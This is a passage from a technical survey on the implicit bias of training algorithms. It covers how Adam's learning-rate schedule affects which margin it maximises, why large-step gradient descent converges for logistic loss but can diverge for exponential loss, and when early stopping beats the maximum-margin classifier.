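| $1/\sqrt t$ | Order $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$ steps | A power of $1/\varepsilon$ |
| $1/t$ | A power of $1/\varepsilon$ | Exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$ |

The estimates assume that no classifier maximises both margins. Fan and Szepesvári tested them on eight data sets of 64 points in 128 dimensions, using a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-11}$, they measured the classifier when Adam's step differed from a scaled gradient step by about 6%. The gap between its Euclidean margin and the maximum was still 83% as large as the gap for the best largest-coordinate solution.

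Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same sequence in two-layer networks trained on two MNIST digits with Adam's default settings. The largest-coordinate margin rose first, then fell while the Euclidean margin slowly increased. This second phase began only after the loss fell below $10^{-7}$, long after training and test accuracy had levelled off.

### How the learning rate changes the answer

Adam's behaviour in deep networks also depends on the learning-rate schedule, even with $\varepsilon=0$. The February 2026 paper on Adam and Muon covered only rates that fall faster than $t^{1/L-1}$. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, later examined rates proportional to $t^a$ with $a>1/L-1$, including constant rates. They used a continuous-time, full-batch version of Adam and assumed that the loss tends to zero and the normalised margin stays above some positive value.

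The first threshold comes from the limited speed at which $v$ can shrink. If Adam moves each weight by about the full learning rate, the weights grow like $t^{a+1}$ and the margins like $t^{L(a+1)}$. For $a<1/L-1$, the exponent $L(a+1)$ is below 1, so the gradients shrink more slowly than any exponential. The running averages can then track the gradients, so $m/\sqrt v$ tends to $\pm1$ for every weight whose gradient is not negligible, and Adam approaches sign descent. In smooth networks whose weights converge in direction, the limit is then a KKT point for the largest-coordinate margin.

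For larger $a$, full-sized steps would make the gradients shrink faster than $\sqrt v$ can. Even if new gradients were zero, $v$ would fall only by the factor $\beta_2$ per step. The ratio $m/\sqrt v$ therefore drops, which slows training until the loss falls at about the same rate as $\sqrt v$:

$$\log\frac1{\mathcal L}\approx\frac t2\log\frac1{\beta_2}.$$

With $\beta_2=0.999$, the loss falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps, whatever the learning rate. The margins now grow in proportion to $t$, so the weights grow like $t^{1/L}$ and move by about $t^{1/L-1}$ per step. Dividing by the learning rate shows that $m/\sqrt v$ shrinks like $t^{-\zeta}$, with

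$$\zeta=a-\Big(\frac1L-1\Big).$$

A second threshold determines whether Adam keeps adapting its scaling of the individual weights. Dividing $v$ by $\beta_2^{\,t}$ removes the steady decay and leaves a growing sum of rescaled squared gradients. Each step increases this sum by a fraction of about $t^{-2\zeta}$. These fractions have a finite total only if $2\zeta>1$, which means $a>1/L-\tfrac12$. In that case, the sum for weight $j$ converges to a finite value $\omega_j$, and early gradients contribute to it permanently, as in AdaGrad.

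| Degree $L$ | First threshold, $1/L-1$ | Second threshold, $1/L-\tfrac12$ | A constant rate ($a=0$) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | At the first threshold |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | At the second threshold |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.17 | Above both |
| 10 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Above both |

At or between the thresholds, Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam still favours the largest-coordinate margin if the gradient converges to a direction with no zero entries. It is not known whether this condition is necessary. A rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ never exceeds the second threshold at any network depth.

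Above the second threshold, no fixed norm describes the outcome. Gronich and Vardi studied whether a function $R(\theta)$ could replace the squared norm, so that every limit of Adam would be a KKT point of minimising $R$ with all margins at least 1. For deep linear networks of any width, they proved that every convex $R$ with this property is constant, which rules out every squared norm. For networks with one unit per layer, they proved this without assuming that $R$ is convex.

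The proof uses one training example that produces large gradients early and another that ends up as the only support vector. The first example mainly determines the scaling $\omega$, and the second determines the late gradients. Changing the starting weights can steer training to any point in a region of the surface where the second example has margin 1. The KKT conditions then require the slope of $R$ along this surface to be zero throughout the region. Repeating the argument for other data sets extends this result to the whole weight space.

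Adam still maximises a margin above the second threshold, but that margin depends on the particular run. Once the scaling has settled, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed relative step size for each weight. Its limit directions are KKT points of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\sum_j\sqrt{\omega_j}\,\theta_j^2\quad\text{subject to every margin being at least 1},$$

apart from weights whose gradients are always zero. This result covers ReLU networks without bias terms as well as linear ones.

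The training point $(2,1)$ gives a sense of the effect. For a linear classifier, the weighted problem has a solution proportional to $(2/\sqrt{\omega_1},\,1/\sqrt{\omega_2})$. If this is the only point, the gradients always have the ratio 2 to 1, and so do $\sqrt{\omega_1}$ and $\sqrt{\omega_2}$. The solution is then $(1,1)$, the same as for sign descent. Now suppose that a second point at $(20,0)$ creates large early gradients for the first weight and makes $\sqrt{\omega_1}$ ten times $\sqrt{\omega_2}$. The solution turns to $(1,5)$, although the second point is not a support vector. (A linear classifier has such a settled scaling only if the learning rate grows faster than $\sqrt t$.)

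Gronich and Vardi tested the thresholds on three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 MNIST images. With $\varepsilon=0$ and small starting weights, a learning rate of $t^{-0.7}$, below both thresholds, gave the largest margin in the largest-coordinate norm. Rates of $t^{-0.1}$ and $t^0$, above both thresholds, gave small, shrinking margins. For every tested rate of $t^{-0.5}$ or higher, the loss fell at close to the predicted speed.

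They repeated the comparison with ordinary starting weights and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$. For most of training, the margins stayed close to those for $\varepsilon=0$. Late in the runs, the Euclidean margin rose and, for learning rates of $t^{-0.5}$ and below, the largest-coordinate margin fell. The schedules still kept their order in the largest-coordinate margin until the end. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ is therefore a reasonable model for most of such a run, but these results do not justify treating Adam as sign descent when the learning rate is constant.

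### Weight decay and the order of the examples

AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step, and this explicit weight decay keeps the weights finite. If Adam moves a weight by $\eta$ and the decay removes $\eta\lambda$ times its size, the two balance at size $1/\lambda$. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 proof by Xie and Li that when AdamW converges on a smooth loss, it reaches a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss with a bound on the largest weight. For a linear classifier on separable data, the solution to this problem again maximises the largest-coordinate margin in the limit as the bound is loosened, by the same argument as for a vanishing penalty.

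The theorems above cover Adam with gradients computed from the whole training set, but in practice training uses small batches. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, showed that giving Adam one example at a time, in a fixed cycle, can change the limit even for linear classifiers with $\varepsilon=0$. The average $v$ then combines the squares of the individual gradients, which can differ greatly from the square of the summed gradient when the individual gradients partly cancel.

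In their clearest case, all coordinates of an example have the same absolute value, as in $(1,1,1,1)$, $(2,2,2,-2)$, $(3,3,-3,-3)$ and $(4,-4,4,-4)$. The entries of each example's gradient then also have equal absolute value, so $v$ is the same for every weight and Adam's scaling does not change the direction of the update. Baek and colleagues proved that one-at-a-time Adam reaches the Euclidean maximum margin on such data if the loss tends to zero and the learning rate falls suitably. Full-batch Adam reaches the largest-coordinate maximum margin instead. On general data, their analysis for $\beta_2$ close to 1 suggests that one-at-a-time Adam maximises the margin in a norm that depends on the data. Signum still reaches the largest-coordinate maximum margin at any batch size if its momentum parameter is close enough to 1.

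## 2023–2026: large steps separate logistic loss from exponential loss

Gradient descent with small steps converges to the same direction under cross-entropy and the exponential loss on separable data. The proofs require steps small enough for the loss to keep falling, but practitioners often train networks with larger ones. The training loss then rises and falls from step to step but decreases over longer periods.

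The classical limit on the step size comes from curvature. If the loss is a parabola with curvature $h$, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. With $\eta>2/h$, the step overshoots and lands farther away than it started. For a general loss whose curvature never exceeds $\beta$, the descent lemma gives

$$\mathcal L(w(t+1))\ \le\ \mathcal L(w(t))-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla\mathcal L(w(t))\|^2 .$$

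The loss therefore falls at every step if $\eta<2/\beta$, but the lemma does not guarantee a decrease for larger steps. Soudry and colleagues used the lemma to show that the gradient tends to zero and that the squared step lengths have a finite sum.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that neural networks usually train in conditions this guarantee does not cover. The sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights, tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then hover there. They called this regime the edge of stability.

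### Any constant step works for the logistic loss

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, Jingfeng Wu, Vladimir Braverman and Jason Lee proved that logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin direction with any constant step size. The loss may oscillate at first, but it eventually falls like $1/t$, and the error in the direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, as with small steps. They assumed that the data are separable and non-degenerate, meaning that the support vectors all have positive dual weights and span the same space as the whole training set.

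They explain the proof with two points, $(\gamma,1)$ and $(\gamma,-1)$, both labelled $+1$. The maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$. If $w$ is the first weight and $v$ the second, the two points push with strengths

$$p_1=\frac1{1+e^{\gamma w+v}},\qquad p_2=\frac1{1+e^{\gamma w-v}},$$

and one step adds $\eta\gamma(p_1+p_2)$ to $w$ and $\eta(p_1-p_2)$ to $v$. The argument then has three stages:

1. The second weight stays bounded. If $v$ is positive, the second point has the smaller margin and pushes harder, so the step moves $v$ back towards zero. It may overshoot, but both pushes lie between 0 and 1, so the step is shorter than $\eta$. Hence $|v|$ never exceeds the larger of its starting value and $\eta$.
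2. The first weight grows like $(\log t)/\gamma$. Since $v$ is bounded, the sum of the pushes stays within constant factors of $e^{-\gamma w}$, which gives the usual logarithmic growth.
3. The second weight settles. Once both margins are large, the change in $v$ is close to $\eta e^{-\gamma w}(e^{-v}-e^{v})$. This is a gradient step on the function $G(v)=e^{v}+e^{-v}$ with an effective step size of $\eta e^{-\gamma w}$, which shrinks like $1/t$. However large $\eta$ is, the effective step eventually becomes small enough for standard arguments, and $v$ converges to the minimum of $G$ at zero.

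The ratio $v/w$ therefore tends to zero. The fall of the loss follows from this at the end, whereas earlier proofs started from it.

For general data, the proof splits the weights into a part along $\hat w$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it. The remainder converges to the minimum of

$$G(r)=\sum_{\text{support vectors}}e^{-r\cdot z_n},$$

where $z_n=y_nx_n$ as before. The non-degeneracy assumption ensures that no direction at right angles to $\hat w$ separates the support vectors, so $G$ has a finite minimum. In the earlier example with the points $(1,2)$ and $(1,-0.5)$, $G$ is $e^{-2v}+e^{0.5v}$, and its minimum is at the familiar value of 0.55. The step size does not appear in $G$, so it cannot change where the remainder settles. It can affect how long this takes, though. The constants in the theorem grow exponentially with $\eta$, so the result does not show whether large steps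 help or hurt.

### The exponential loss diverges on two points

Wu, Braverman and Lee also proved that training with the exponential loss can diverge on the same two points. If $\gamma<\tfrac14$, the step size is at least 4, and the starting weights satisfy $0\le w\le2$ and $|v|\ge1$, then the loss goes to infinity, $v$ changes sign at every step, and $|v|$ stays at least $2\gamma w$. The direction of the weights therefore never converges.

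Take $\gamma=0.2$, a step size of 4 and starting weights $(0,1)$:

| Step | Weights, exponential loss | Exponential loss | Weights, logistic loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 3.09 | (0, 1) | 1.63 |
| 1 | (2.47, −8.40) | 2,718 | (0.80, −0.85) | 1.41 |
| 2 | (2,177, 10,865) | about $10^{4{,}530}$ | (1.55, 0.74) | 1.23 |
| 3 | too large for ordinary arithmetic | – | (2.24, −0.65) | 1.09 |
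| 4 | – | – | (2.88, 0.55) | 0.96 |

At the start, the point $(0.2,-1)$ is misclassified with a margin of −1. At that margin, the slope of the loss has magnitude 2.72 for the exponential loss and 0.73 for the logistic loss. Both steps carry the second weight past zero, so the other point becomes the misclassified one. Under the exponential loss, its margin is −7.9 and the slope has magnitude 2,718, so the next step overshoots much further in the opposite direction. Under the logistic loss, its margin is only −0.69, and the slope's magnitude cannot exceed 1 at any margin. The second weight keeps changing sign but shrinks in magnitude, and by step 4 the classifier gets both points right.

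Each step under exponential loss is so much larger than the previous ones that the weights end up pointing almost exactly along the last misclassified example. They alternate between the directions of $(0.2,1)$ and $(0.2,-1)$, each about 79 degrees from the maximum-margin direction. This happens only if $v$ starts away from zero, because at $v=0$ the two examples' gradients cancel in that coordinate and $v$ remains zero.

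A step size of 4 is far too large for the small-step theory of the exponential loss, which requires $\eta<1/\mathcal L(w(0))\approx0.32$. For the logistic loss on these points, 4 is the classical limit, so the table does not yet show the logistic loss oscillating.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, isolated the cause of the divergence with a flattened exponential loss. This loss is $e^{-q}$ for positive margins and $1-q$ for the rest, so the tail is unchanged but the slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Their convergence guarantees for large steps cover this loss as well as the logistic loss. In the example, the first step with the flattened loss moves the second weight to −1.53 instead of −8.40. The divergence therefore comes from the exponential loss's unbounded gradient at negative margins, where the shape of the loss has no effect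 on the limit when steps are small.

### What the MNIST runs show

Wu, Braverman and Lee trained a four-layer fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images to illustrate the effect of large steps. They used cross-entropy for the ten digits and computed each gradient from all 1,000 images, so random sampling could not cause oscillations. With a step size of 0.01, the loss fell steadily and the sharpness stayed below $2/\eta=200$. With a step size of 0.1, the loss oscillated, the sharpness at times exceeded $2/\eta=20$, and the network reached better test accuracy. In logistic regression on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 8, the loss also oscillated with step sizes of 0.1 and above, but still fell in the long run.

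The logistic regression runs illustrate the theorem directly. The network runs show similar oscillations in a nonlinear model with ten classes, which the theorem does not cover. They do not show that a larger margin caused the better test accuracy, because the larger steps could have changed the solution in other ways. They also do not compare cross-entropy with the exponential loss, so the evidence that the two losses behave differently comes from the two-point theorem.

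### Oscillation followed by faster progress

With a step size of 20, the logistic loss does oscillate on the two points. Starting again from $(0,1)$, gradient descent gives:

| Step | Weights | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.63 |
| 1 | (4.0, −8.2) | 7.44 |
| 2 | (8.0, 11.7) | 10.14 |
| 5 | (20.0, −8.3) | 4.33 |
| 8 | (31.7, 10.5) | 4.14 |
| 10 | (39.2, 8.6) | 1.12 |
| 11 | (41.9, −4.9) | 0.030 |
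| 12 | (42.0, −4.3) | 0.016 |

The second weight swings back and forth, but both points always increase the first weight. At step 11 the first weight is large enough for the classifier to get both points right despite the swing, and the loss falls steadily from then on. With a step size of 4, reaching a loss of 0.016 takes about 390 steps instead of 12.

Wu and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally, without the non-degeneracy assumption, for the average logistic loss over $n$ examples with inputs of norm at most 1 and a maximum margin of $\gamma$. Training begins with an unstable phase, in which the loss may rise, and ends with a stable phase, in which it falls at every step. The stable phase begins no later than when the average loss drops to $1/\eta$. The curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds the loss itself, so at that point the sharpness is at most $1/\eta$, half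 the $2/\eta$ threshold above which gradient descent can become unstable.

The proof again depends on the bounded push. Let $P$ be the average push, let $w_*$ be the maximum-margin direction with length 1, and measure the distance from the weights to a target $u=u_1+\frac{\eta}{2\gamma}w_*$, where $u_1$ is any vector. One step changes the squared distance by

$$2\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L\cdot(u_1-w)+\eta^2\Big(\frac1\gamma\nabla\mathcal L\cdot w_*+\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\Big).$$

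A large step can do harm only through the second term. But $\nabla\mathcal L\cdot w_*$ is at most $-\gamma P$ and the gradient's norm is at most $P$, so the bracket is at most $P^2-P$, which is never positive because $P$ cannot exceed 1. The remaining term is the same as in the theory of small steps, except that the target must lie $\eta/(2\gamma)$ farther out. The argument fails under the exponential loss because $P$ can be far greater than 1.

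The unstable phase lasts at most on the order of $\max(\eta,n)/\gamma^2$ steps. After $t$ further steps, the loss is at most of order $1/(\gamma^2\eta t)$, up to logarithmic factors. Larger steps therefore reduce the loss faster in the stable phase but may delay the start of that phase. If training runs for $T$ steps in total, choosing $\eta$ proportional to $\gamma^2T$ leaves at least half of them for the stable phase and gives a loss of order $(\log T)^2/(\gamma^4T^2)$.

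Wu and colleagues also showed that a constant step size cannot reach this speed without oscillations. For some pairs of points, if a constant step size never raises the loss, the loss stays at or above a constant times $1/T$. The normalised steps described earlier are even faster, but they require a step size that grows during training. For stochastic gradient descent on one new example at a time, the same methods showed no clear benefit from large steps.

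### How long the unstable phase lasts

The bound on the length of the unstable phase grows in proportion to $\eta$ and comes from a worst-case argument. While the average loss is above $1/\eta$, each step moves the weights by at least a constant multiple of $\gamma$ along $w_*$. The norm of the weights is at most of order $\eta/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors, so the loss can stay above $1/\eta$ for at most about $\eta/\gamma^2$ steps.

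Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, found that progress is much faster with two-dimensional data. The weights with a loss below roughly $1/\eta$ form a region around the maximum-margin direction that widens with distance from the origin. To remain unstable, gradient descent must keep jumping across this region, and the jumps must get longer as it widens. A jump that long also carries the weights forward, multiplying their component along $w_*$ by at least $1+\gamma^2$. The first step from zero already takes this component to at least $\gamma\eta/2$, so only a limited number of such jumps can fit below the upper bound of order $\eta/\gamma$, and $\eta$ cancels out. The unstable phase therefore ends within a time of order

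$$\frac n\gamma+\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\gamma^2},$$

for all sufficiently large $\eta$, and they proved that no better bound is possible apart from logarithmic factors. On 256 MNIST images sorted into two classes, the length of the unstable phase likewise did not grow as they increased the step size exponentially.

They conjectured that the step size does not matter in higher dimensions either. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved this in October. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with a small enough fixed margin, the longest possible unstable phase grows like

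$$(\log\eta)^{\min(n-2,\,d-2)}.$$

Three points in three dimensions are enough for it to grow like $\log\eta$. One example brings the weights to a suitable position after the first step. The other two then alternately drive the updates. While one drives them, the other contributes almost nothing, but its margin keeps changing until it becomes influential again. Each round covers a constant fraction of the remaining distance, so there can be about $\log\eta$ rounds, and each additional example and dimension can add another layer of rounds.

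In the same month, Gong and Li (2026) proved a bound of the form $C(\ln\eta)^p$ in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*. Their exponent $p$ depends only on the margin and the number of dimensions that the data span, and they give an explicit formula for $C$. They also showed that there is no unstable phase if the inputs have length at most 1 and $\gamma\ge1/\sqrt2$. Every $z_n$ then lies within 45 degrees of $w_*$, so no two are more than 90 degrees apart, and one example's contribution to an update never lowers the margin of another.

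With these bounds, a step size of $\eta=1/\varepsilon$ reaches a loss of $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. However, the exponent can be large. For ten examples in ten dimensions it is 8, and at $\eta=10^6$, $(\ln\eta)^8$ is 1.3 billion, much larger than $\eta$. Ignoring constants, the older linear bound is tighter until $\eta$ reaches about $2\times10^{11}$. These bounds are all worst-case, and the MNIST runs suggest that ordinary data need fewer steps.

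### A low loss without a large margin

The loss can fall quickly without the margin growing quickly. In the two-point example with a step size of 20, the normalised margin at step 12 is 0.097, about half the maximum of 0.2. With a step size of 4, the classifier has essentially the full margin by the time it reaches the same loss. The larger steps reached that loss with a longer weight vector in a worse direction.

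This gap can be much wider for very large steps. Suppose $\eta=10^6$ and the weight vector has a norm of similar size. Raw margins of about 14 reduce the loss to $10^{-6}$, but the normalised margin is then only 0.000014. Wu and colleagues note that their analysis gives no useful margin guarantee when the step size grows with the training budget. For a fixed step size, the usual theorem applies from the start of the stable phase, so the direction still converges to the maximum margin if training continues long enough.

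The limit of very large steps explains why early training does not specifically favour a large margin. If we measure the weights in units of $\eta$, each example's coefficient in the logistic gradient becomes almost exactly 1 if the example is misclassified and 0 if it is correctly classified. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Tyurin that connects this limit to a batch version of the perceptron, a classical algorithm that corrects only mistakes. The perceptron stops at the first separating classifier it finds, whatever its margin.

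### Data that break the guarantees

Separability matters more with large steps than with small ones. An earlier example had three copies of the point $(0,1)$, two labelled $+1$ and one labelled $-1$, and small steps on the logistic loss took the second weight to $\ln2\approx0.69$. The curvature at that value is $2/3$, so steps above 3 are unstable. With a step size of 10 and a start at zero, the weight ends up cycling through approximately 4.9, −4.9 and 14.9, so the predicted label for this point keeps changing.

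*Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) examines when such cycles occur. Gradient descent converges from nearby starting points if the step size is below $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature at the solution. In one dimension, it converges from every starting point if the step size is below $1/\lambda$, but for any step size between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$ some data set produces a stable cycle. In higher dimensions, cycles can occur even with step sizes below $1/\lambda$. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that these constructions use a few very large inputs that act as outliers, and asks whether inputs of equal length would rule out the cycles.

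An explicit penalty on the weights also gives the loss a finite minimum, but large steps can still help. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) proved in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* that, on separable data, large step sizes reduce the number of steps gradient descent needs from about $\kappa$ to about $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature.

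In adversarial training, which replaces each input with the worst nearby one, large steps preserve the limit direction but can lose the speed-up. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, let an adversary change each coordinate by up to $c$. They proved that if the data remain separable after such changes, logistic regression with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest worst-case margin. Their proof does not need the non-degeneracy assumption made in 2023. But on some data sets the loss rises infinitely often, so training never enters a stable phase. For any given number of steps, there is also a data set on which no constant step size brings the loss below a fixed positive level. The adversary adds $c\|w\|_1$ to the exponent of each example's loss, and this term has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Its slope does not shrink near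 the kink, so small weights can keep jumping across zero.

### Networks and more than two classes

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, extended the two phases to two-layer networks with smooth hidden units and fixed output weights. They showed that once the average logistic loss is low enough, it falls at every step and the normalised margin rises almost steadily to a limit. They did not prove that this limit is the largest possible margin. For 6,000 examples and SiLU units (a smooth relative of ReLU), the result requires an average loss below about 0.000004, or lower still if the step size is very large.

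Proving that training gets there required stronger assumptions. The data must be linearly separable, so a linear classifier would already suffice, and the slope of every hidden unit's activation function must be bounded away from zero, which excludes standard ReLU, GELU and SiLU. Under these assumptions, the unstable phase ends within a time proportional to the step size, and large steps again achieve a loss of order $1/T^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues covered two-layer ReLU networks without requiring linear separability, but only for networks so wide that they behave like linear models throughout training. The required width grows at least as fast as $\eta^2$.

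Cai and colleagues also trained a four-layer network with GELU units to distinguish aeroplanes from cars on 6,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a step size of 0.2, the loss oscillated before it settled, and test accuracy was better than with a step size of 0.005. The normalised margin increased and levelled off in both runs. Their theorem does not apply to this network, because the theorem requires the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to stay bounded, and that gradient can grow with the weights when several layers train together.

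These large-step theorems all assume two classes. Cross-entropy with more classes also limits each example's total contribution to the gradient, so it shares the mechanism that protects the logistic loss. However, this work provides only experimental support for multiclass cross-entropy and for deep networks in which all layers are trained.

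## 2019–2026: when stopping early beats the maximum margin

On separable data, gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, but that classifier may not predict well, especially when some training labels are wrong. If the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels, so the maximum-margin classifier fits every wrong label too.

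### Fitting wrong labels without harm

Sometimes this does no damage. Statisticians speak of benign overfitting when a classifier fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts almost as well as the best possible one. The usual model is

$$x=y\mu+z,$$

where $y$ is the true label, $\mu$ is a fixed vector and $z$ is random noise in $p$ dimensions. The recorded label sometimes differs from $y$.

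Suppose a training set has 100 examples in 100,000 dimensions, with $\|\mu\|^2=200$, noise of variance 1 in every coordinate and ten reversed labels. Each noise vector has a squared length of about 100,000, and any two are almost at right angles. The classifier can therefore fit each example's recorded label using that example's noise, with little effect on the other examples. If we ignore the small overlaps between noise vectors, the hard-margin solution gives every example a margin of exactly 1, so all 100 are support vectors. On new inputs, the margin for the true label averages 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the classifier makes about four errors in a million.

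Adding dimensions can increase the error. With 100 million dimensions and the same $\mu$, the error would be about 44%, because the memorised noise would outweigh the signal.

In *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, Chatterji and Long (2020) proved that the maximum-margin classifier can be nearly optimal even if an adversary chooses up to a fixed share of the labels to corrupt. In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) extended the theory of noisy labels to stronger signals and heavier-tailed noise. The noise vectors must be nearly orthogonal, but their lengths can differ. If their coordinates have bounded fourth moments, a dimension of order $n^2$ is enough to make $n$ noise vectors nearly orthogonal.

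When the noise variance differs between directions, Hashimoto and colleagues replace the dimension in their conditions with the ratio $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\|\Sigma\|_F$, where $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance matrix. If all the variances are equal, the ratio is $\sqrt p$, or about 45 in 2,000 dimensions. If the variance of coordinate $i$ is $1/i^2$, the ratio stays below 1.6 however many coordinates there are. Harmless overfitting of this kind therefore requires many directions with similar variances.

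*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) shows that an intercept adds requirements on the dimension, which are strictest when labels are noisy. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) proves a similar result for finite-width neural networks trained on the logistic loss. But *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) describes noisy problems in which the excess error of a classifier that fits every label never disappears, and early stopping provably does better. In its experiments, random labels in CIFAR-10 also harmed ResNets, though wider networks were harmed less.

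### A larger margin with a larger error

Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, derived exact formulas for the case where the number of dimensions is a fixed multiple $\psi$ of the number of examples. In their simplest model, the inputs have the same variance in every direction, and the probability of each label depends on the input's position along one true direction.

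Once $\psi$ is large enough for the data to be separable, raising it further increases both the maximum margin and the test error, which approaches 50%. The extra dimensions make the training set easier to separate but carry no information about the labels. A classical margin bound on the error has the wrong trend here and never falls below 1. Simulations with 800 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

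In a second model, some of the added dimensions were informative. The margin kept increasing as dimensions were added, but the test error fell until the classifier had all 800 informative features, twice the number of examples, and then rose.

In their third model, which imitates a two-layer network with random hidden weights, the test error keeps falling as the number of features grows. With very many features, the maximum-margin classifier behaves like a soft-margin linear classifier, which tolerates some margin violations. Montanari and colleagues conjectured that real random-feature networks follow the same formulas, and their simulations support this.

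### Stopping early in noisy logistic regression

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared the maximum-margin limit with earlier points on the same training path. Their inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and a true weight vector $w^*$ determines the probability of each label:

$$\Pr(y=1\mid x)=\frac1{1+e^{-w^*\cdot x}}.$$

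The labels are noisy, so even $w^*$ misclassifies a fixed share of new examples. The inputs vary in at least $n$ directions, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so the training set is still separable.

A classifier can fall short of $w^*$ in three ways: a higher error rate, a higher logistic loss on new data, or inaccurate probabilities. The calibration error $\mathcal C$ measures the last of these as the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities. The three are related by

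$$\text{excess error rate}\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\mathcal C}\ \le\ \sqrt{2\times\text{excess logistic loss}}.$$

A nearly optimal logistic loss therefore guarantees accurate probabilities and a nearly optimal error rate.

For every problem of this type, Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a suitable stopping time approaches the best possible logistic loss as $n$ grows. The proof compares the weights $w_t$ after $t$ steps with any fixed vector $u$. If $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the average training loss and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, then

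$$\frac{\|w_t-u\|^2}{2\eta t}+\hat{\mathcal L}(w_t)\ \le\ \hat{\mathcal L}(u)+\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}.$$

If $u=w^*$ and training stops as soon as the training loss is no higher than that of $w^*$, the argument in Shamir's proof for separable data shows that the stopped weights are at most about twice as long as $w^*$. Among weights of limited length, training loss and loss on new data are close when $n$ is large, so the stopped classifier cannot be much worse than $w^*$. Its excess loss falls like $1/\sqrt n$ or faster, up to logarithmic factors. If $w^*$ has infinite length, the proof uses a truncated version instead.

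If training continues to the limit, the logistic loss on new data grows without bound and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. For an input whose label is $+1$ with probability 0.8, the best score is $\ln 4\approx1.39$. If the limiting classifier labels this input $+1$, the score keeps growing and the predicted probability approaches 1 instead of 0.8.

The direction of the weights can also be poor. Wu and colleagues considered problems with $n$ training examples in which the true scores depend on only a few directions but the inputs vary in roughly $n\ln n$. With high probability, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this bound requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, an upper bound on the excess error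 falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, so 16 times as many examples are enough to halve it. A small excess error therefore takes polynomially many examples with early stopping, but exponentially many for any linear classifier that fits every label.

Their simulation used 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. Coordinate $i$ had variance $1/i^2$, and $w^*$ was 1 in the first 100 coordinates and 0 in the rest. Even $w^*$ misclassifies about 29% of new examples. The logistic loss and the error rate were both close to optimal at a suitable stopping time, and both got worse as gradient descent continued towards fitting every label. The variances fall so quickly that this problem is far from the conditions for harmless overfitting.

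### Why fitting every label costs accuracy

Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, proved a related result for two Gaussian classes with randomly reversed labels. They no longer needed the true classifier to depend on only a few directions. When the signal has moderate strength and the number of dimensions $d$ is at least a constant multiple of $n$, every linear classifier that fits all the labels has an excess error of at least order

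$$\frac{n}{(\sqrt n+\sqrt d)^2}.$$

A rough argument explains this expression. We can rescale the inputs to have variance 1 in every direction. A constant share of the $n$ recorded labels disagree with the true score, so the weights need an extra component $v$ that outweighs the score on those examples. The sum of $(v\cdot x_i)^2$ over the training set must therefore be at least of order $n$. This sum is at most about $(\sqrt n+\sqrt d)^2\|v\|^2$, which gives a lower bound on $\|v\|^2$. On a new input, $v$ adds random noise with variance $\|v\|^2$, and the excess error grows in proportion to that variance.

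When $d$ is far larger than $n$, the lower limit is close to zero, so it is consistent with harmless overfitting. When $d$ is about $n\ln n$, the limit is of order $1/\ln n$.

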